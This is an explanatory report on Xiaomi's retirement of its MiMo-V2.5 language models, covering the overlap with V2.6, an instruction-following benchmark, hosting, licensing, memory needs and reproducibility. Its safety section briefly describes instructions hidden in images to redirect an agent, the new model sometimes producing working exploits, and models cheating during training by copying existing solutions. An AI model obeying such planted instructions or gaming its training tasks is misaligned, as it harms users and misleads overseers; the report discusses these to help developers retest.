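Both generations were available for 22 days, which was ample time for a team that already had a set of test tasks to compare them. At Artificial Analysis's average costs, running 200 tasks would cost about $10 on MiMo-V2.5-Pro and $26 on MiMo-V2.6-Pro, so five runs on each model would cost about $180. If ten tasks ran at a time and each took 10 to 12 minutes, one run would take about three and a half hours on the old model and four on the new one.

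Preparing the test usually takes much longer than running it. Someone has to choose representative tasks, write down what a good answer looks like, check that the grading works, and remove any private customer data. A team starting from nothing might have been able to prepare 20 or 30 important tasks, but hardly 200, in the two full working days between the notice and rerouting.

Small test sets have little statistical power. If the new model fixes four tasks out of 25 and breaks one, the p-value is 0.375, even though the proportions look better than in the larger example. A test this small can catch a serious fault, such as answers in the wrong format, but not a modest decline in quality.

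So Xiaomi's schedule worked for teams that test each new model when it comes out. Others needed a longer overlap after the announcement.

### Following what users want

One independent study has tested the new models on a problem that affects many applications: users often leave out things they need. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TiGanEval, a benchmark with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. In one example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a feature that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so an agent that does only what the user asked will charge customers twice.

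Each task has five requirements, and an agent succeeds only if its work meets all of them. The agent can discover all five from the project's code, records or behaviour. Each task comes with two instructions. One states all five requirements, and the other includes only what a user with a partial understanding would say. The partial version never covers more than two requirements, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none.

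| Share of tasks completed | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction, first submission | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| Partial instruction, first submission | 28.1% | 18.8% |
| Partial instruction, within four submissions | 62.5% | 45.3% |
| Partial instruction taken literally, first submission | 10.9% | 6.3% |

Between submissions, a simulated user reported a problem the work had caused, such as a double charge. These reports helped both models a great deal, but neither did as well as it had with the full instruction.

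Other models also show the drop. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had the highest success rate of the twelve models on the first submission with a partial instruction, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol was only 10.9%.

The results could matter to former users of MiMo-V2.5, whose requests Xiaomi sent to the Flash model. Flash matches Pro when instructions are complete but does worse when they are not. With incomplete instructions, Pro fully completed 18 tasks and Flash completed 12, a gap that could be due to chance. But Pro also met more of the individual requirements, 69.4% against 55.3%, so the difference is probably real. An application whose users write short, vague requests may do better with Pro, which costs about three times as much per token.

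The last row of the table shows how much the developer's instructions matter. For that row, the researchers told the models to treat the user's request as the complete specification, whereas for the first-submissions row above it, they told the models to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed. A developer who told MiMo-V2.5 to do exactly what users asked, perhaps to stop it making unwanted changes, may want to test whether that instruction still makes sense.

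Liu and colleagues did not test either V2.5 model, so their results do not show whether the switch made MiMo better or worse at working out what users want.

### Why safety tests of V2.5 do not carry over

Before deploying a chatbot or agent, a company may test whether the system refuses dangerous requests, protects private data and stays within its permissions, but the results apply only to the model tested. Training determines much of this behaviour, and Xiaomi trained the new generation differently, so MiMo-V2.6-Pro could answer a request that MiMo-V2.5-Pro refused, or refuse one that the older model answered. In the 2023 study of ChatGPT, the share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5% in three months, which might suit a bank but not a sexual health clinic.

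The old model may have passed some tests only because it lacked the skill to do harm. On ExploitGym, MiMo-V2.5-Pro almost never turned a security flaw into a working attack, while its replacement sometimes did. If a company gave the old model access to its internal network and saw no successful attacks, that may have reflected the model's lack of skill more than its restraint. The company would have to repeat that test even if the new model refused the same requests.

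Image input creates another gap for users of the Pro model. An attacker can hide instructions for an agent in a picture, such as a screenshot containing the text "forward the user's files". MiMo-V2.5-Pro rejected all images, so its users had no reason to test for this attack. A filter that checks only the text of incoming messages would miss it.

Xiaomi's figure for cheating during training, below 2% of attempts, is also hard to apply to real use. It comes from environments without network access, where Xiaomi told the model not to look for existing solutions. Agents in ordinary use often have network access and no such instruction. Copying a published fix becomes a problem if the company using the agent cannot accept the code's licence, or if it is judging the agent's programming ability by whether it succeeds.

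Xiaomi has published little that would help developers decide what to retest. The technical report for V2.6 has no section on safety, and its list of reinforcement learning tasks adds up to 100% without a safety category, whereas Xiaomi had trained a specialist safety model to help teach MiMo-V2.5-Pro. V2.6 could still have had safety training before or after the main training run. Neither Xiaomi's report nor TiGanEval compares the two generations on refusals, cheating or following users' intent.

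Developers with safety tests from the V2.5 period can at least reuse the questions. They should put those questions to V2.6 with the application's own instructions and tools in place, because a model can refuse a request in a plain chat and still carry it out as one step of a longer task.

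## What remained of MiMo-V2.5 after the shutdown

Xiaomi stopped serving the two models on 21 October. People who had downloaded the weights could still run the models, and other companies could still sell access from their own servers. By late November, only a few companies still did.

### What the licence allows

The MIT licence covers both finished models and their base versions, according to Xiaomi. It lets people use the models commercially, train them further, modify the weights, pass them on and charge for them, as long as they include the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence comes with no warranty, so Xiaomi has no duty under it to fix faults or keep the files online.

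Xiaomi could delete the downloads or publish later versions on stricter terms, but it probably could not take the rights back from people who already have copies. The MIT licence has no end date and no clause that lets the owner cancel it. Unlike the Apache 2.0 licence, it is not explicitly irrevocable, which leaves some room for legal argument. A company that had built a product relying on the licence would still have a strong defence.

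Nothing suggests that Xiaomi has removed the official downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, or from its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. The best direct evidence is from before the shutdown. In late August, Xiaomi's Hugging Face page for the Pro model showed 54,742 downloads in a month, including repeated and partial downloads. In early December, *MiMo (Xiaomi)*, a list of instructions from the open-source program vLLM for running the models with it, still included both models.

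Copies of MiMo-V2.5 also exist outside Xiaomi's repository. For example, a Hugging Face user called dshive has reposted it. Storing a private copy is also cheap, because even the Pro model takes up only about a terabyte.

### Who still offered the models

OpenRouter kept both old names and did not redirect them to MiMo-V2.6. Its listing for the Pro model, *Xiaomi*, shows that `xiaomi/mimo-v2.5-pro` still led to MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 22 November, a month after Xiaomi's own name for the model had stopped working. The cloud company DigitalOcean was then the model's only host. On 17 November, OpenRouter listed Venice as the only host for MiMo-V2.5.

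| Model and host | Date | Input / output, per million tokens | Cached input | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi | before rerouting | $0.435 / $0.87 | $0.0036 | 1 million tokens |
| V2.5-Pro, DigitalOcean | 22 November | $0.48 / $1.80 | $0.096 | 262,144 tokens |
| V2.5, Xiaomi | before rerouting | $0.14 / $0.28 | $0.0028 | 1 million tokens |
| V2.5, Venice | 17 November | $0.40 / $2.00 | $0.08 | 1 million tokens |

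Staying with the old models had become expensive, especially for agents with long histories. For example, Xiaomi charged about 0.12 cents for a request to the Pro model with 100,000 tokens of cached history, 1,000 tokens of new input and 500 tokens of output. DigitalOcean charged about 1.1 cents, about nine times as much.

DigitalOcean was also slow. OpenRouter measured its speed at 13 tokens per second. MiMo-V2.5-Pro wrote an average of 30,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, which would take about 38 minutes at that speed.

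Customers had more choice in September, when OpenRouter listed five hosts for MiMo-V2.5, including Xiaomi, and the cheapest charged $0.238 per million output tokens. The app that used the model most was Freebuff, a free coding tool funded by ads. A business like that could hardly have afforded Venice's output price, which was more than eight times the cheapest September rate.

The Pro model soon lost its remaining host on the list too. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives 23 November as the end of support for MiMo-V2.5-Pro on its shared service, 33 days after Xiaomi's shutdown. DigitalOcean recommended GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. By 1 December, DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* listed no Xiaomi models. It is unclear whether another company then took over the Pro model on OpenRouter.

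Some hosts sell access directly, so the models may have remained available from them for longer. In September, Doubleword offered MiMo-V2.5-Pro at $0.44 and $0.87, and DeepInfra's *XiaomiMiMo/MiMo-V2.5-Pro* listed a promotional price of $0.39 and $1.17. It is unknown whether either company kept the model after 21 October. LLM Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter, lists only the V2.6 models on its *Xiaomi API* page.

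MiMo-V2-Flash had lost its hosts even faster. According to OpenRouter, no provider has served it there since 17 July, less than three weeks after Xiaomi retired it. When Novita AI (2026) removed it from its shared service, customers could still pay to run it on a dedicated endpoint, a server reserved for one customer. Similarly, DigitalOcean dropped several other models from its shared service on 10 November but still offers them on dedicated servers, according to its *Recent Release Notes* (2026).

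### How much memory the models need

The vLLM list gives these figures for the memory needed to run the old and new models:

| | Parameters | Memory in the list | Bits per weight, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 1,224 GB | 8.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 680 GB | 4.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 311 billion | 374 GB | 8.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 309 billion | 208 GB | 4.5 |

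The last column assumes that the list adds a margin of 20% to the size of the weights:

memory = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 × 1.2

For MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 1.02 trillion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each take 1,020 GB, and the 20% margin brings the total to 1,224 GB. The same calculation fits MiMo-V2.5.

The list labels all four models FP8, an 8-bit number format, but this cannot be right for most of the V2.6 weights. At 8 bits, the new models would need 1,224 and 371 GB. The reported figures are lower and fit the 4-bit format Xiaomi used in training.

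The average is slightly above 4 bits for two reasons. In MXFP4, every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Xiaomi also seems to have used the format only for the experts. If the experts in MiMo-V2.6-Flash have the same dimensions as those in MiMo-V2.5, the memory works out as follows:

- Each expert has three tables of 4,096 × 2,048 numbers, or about 25.2 million weights.
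- With 256 experts in each of 47 layers, that makes 302.8 billion weights. At 4.25 bits each, they take up 160.9 GB.
- The other 6.2 billion weights take up 12.4 GB at 16 bits each.
- The total is 173.3 GB, or 208 GB with the margin.

This is exactly the figure in the list. For the Pro model, the same method gives about 685 GB, close to the listed 680.

The FP8 label may come from Xiaomi's file tags. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-FP4-DFlash*, a 4-bit version of the old Pro model, is tagged both `mxfp4` and `fp8`, so a list generated automatically from tags could show the wrong one.

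With that 4-bit version, people can also keep using MiMo-V2.5-Pro without 1,224 GB of memory. By the same calculation, the 4-bit version needs about as much memory as MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Xiaomi converted only the experts to 4 bits, according to its description of the model, which dshive has also reposted.

### What it costs to run them

vLLM's *XiaomiMiMo/MiMo-V2.5-Pro* recommends eight of Nvidia's H200 processors for the 8-bit Pro model. Each has 141 GB of memory, so together they have 1,128 GB, less than the 1,224 GB in vLLM's own list. The model still fits, because the 20% is only a rule of thumb, but there is little room for anything else. The recipe lets vLLM use 95% of the memory, or 1,072 GB. After loading 1,020 GB of weights, about 52 GB remains.

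That space has to hold the attention data. In each of the ten layers that cover the whole context, the model stores 8 sets of 320 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number:

10 × 8 × 320 × 2 = 51,200 bytes per token

A full context of 1,048,576 tokens therefore takes up 53.7 GB, slightly more than the memory left. The server could handle many short conversations at once, but not one of the maximum length. This may be why DigitalOcean offered only a quarter of the original context window. In its example for the full window, Xiaomi spreads the model across 16 processors. With the 4-bit version, eight H200s would have room for about nine full-length conversations.

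DigitalOcean rents out a server with eight H200s for $35.78 an hour, or about $26,000 for a month of continuous use. At DigitalOcean's former price for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an hour's rent would have bought 19.9 million output tokens. Ignoring the cost of input, a private server would have to generate about 5,500 tokens per second to match that price, enough to serve 115 users at once at the speed of Xiaomi's old service. Most companies with a single application would use far fewer tokens than that. It makes more sense to rent a server for a few hours to repeat an experiment, or to run one permanently if private data must not leave the company.

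The smaller model is much easier to run. vLLM's *XiaomiMiMo/MiMo-V2.5* recommends four H200s, and a 4-bit version can run on workstation hardware. In *MiMo-V2.5-0703-NVFP4*, Hugging Face user mitomtuna describes running that version on four Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards with text, images, audio and video, and the full context window. In a short test, it generated 488 tokens per second. A version for three cards also worked, with half the context window.

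Developers can also run MiMo-V2.5-Pro on non-Nvidia hardware. When Xiaomi released the weights, it named AMD, Amazon and several Chinese chipmakers among the companies that had adapted their chips to the model.

### Why the same weights can give different results

In September, OpenRouter published scores for MiMo-V2.5 at different hosts on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test:

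| Host | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 82.8% |
| Novita AI | 81.8% |
| StreamLake | 81.6% |
| OpenRouter's automatic choice of host | 74.0% |
| Parasail | 68.3% |

The test has 198 questions, so the top three scores differ by about two questions, which could easily be chance. Parasail got about 29 fewer questions right than Xiaomi, which is very unlikely to be chance. OpenRouter does not explain the gap. Parasail may have used less precise weights, a low output limit that cut off the model's reasoning, or different default settings.

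Thinking mode alone can change scores substantially. On the same test, Artificial Analysis scored MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 86.6% with thinking and 76.2% without, according to figures reproduced by OpenRouter. Unlike Xiaomi's API, the vLLM recipes leave thinking off unless the request turns it on. A developer who moved a program from Xiaomi's API to a private server without changing its requests could lose about ten points and mistakenly attribute the drop to the weights.

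The setting also has a different name. To get Xiaomi's old default with vLLM, a developer has to add this to the request:

```json
"chat_template_kwargs": {"enable_thinking": true}
```

Xiaomi recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a `top_p` of 0.95 for private servers, the same values it enforced in thinking mode. The vLLM recipes start the server with vLLM's defaults, which leave `top_p` at 1.0, so developers have to set it to 0.95 themselves.

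Even with identical settings, different software or hardware can change the text, because it may add the same numbers in a different order. Computers round as they calculate, so the order can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a model does billions of such additions per token. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after that word may then differ.

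### Two corrections and a second set of weights

Copies of MiMo-V2.5 can differ because Xiaomi corrected two configuration files after the release. These files tell the software how to assemble the model and how to prepare text for it. Xiaomi warned that the old files could make the model perform worse and asked people who had downloaded them to replace them. Someone who downloaded the model in the first days and never updated it may still be running the faulty version.

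The weights changed in July, when Xiaomi published *MiMo-V2.5-DFlash*, a version with a faster speculative decoder. Its description page is empty. mitomtuna compared the files with the April release and found changes in every weight file, including in the experts and routers, although the image and audio networks were the same.

The two versions may behave much alike. In mitomtuna's test, the new decoder produced 5.7 tokens per pass with the July weights and 5.9 with the April ones, so it predicted both models about equally well. But the test used only one prompt, and Xiaomi has not explained what it changed. It is also unknown whether Xiaomi's API switched to the July weights while keeping the name `mimo-v2.5`.

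### Repeating published research

Researchers can still run new experiments on MiMo-V2.5, but they cannot restore Xiaomi's service exactly as it was. The only direct record of that service is therefore the saved answers from before 14 October.

A repeated study should aim for similar scores, not identical text. It helps to start with a test that has a known result. Artificial Analysis measured MiMo-V2.5 at 84.9% on GPQA Diamond, and Vals AI, another testing company, measured it at 81.6%. If a private server scores 68%, something is probably wrong with the setup, and the researcher should find the fault before drawing conclusions from other tests.

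Studies that used OpenRouter may include answers from several hosts, which differ in quality as shown above, unless the researchers chose a specific one. Any request for a V2.5 model that OpenRouter forwarded to Xiaomi between 14 and 21 October would have gone to MiMo-V2.6. To make a study repeatable, researchers should record the host, the date and all settings, or, if they run the model themselves, the exact version of the files and the software.

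### The speech models and Xiaomi's retirement page

By 24 November, Xiaomi had added no models to its retirement page, which still listed no end date for the V2.5 speech models. It also had not corrected the conflicting times for the start of rerouting.

Users of the speech models may have less protection if Xiaomi does retire them. The April release of public weights included only MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so it didn't give these users a speech model to run on their own servers.

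The retirement page also omits MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed, a faster service that used the 4-bit weights. Xiaomi's API reference now lists only the V2.6 version of UltraSpeed, so the company seems to have replaced the V2.5 version.
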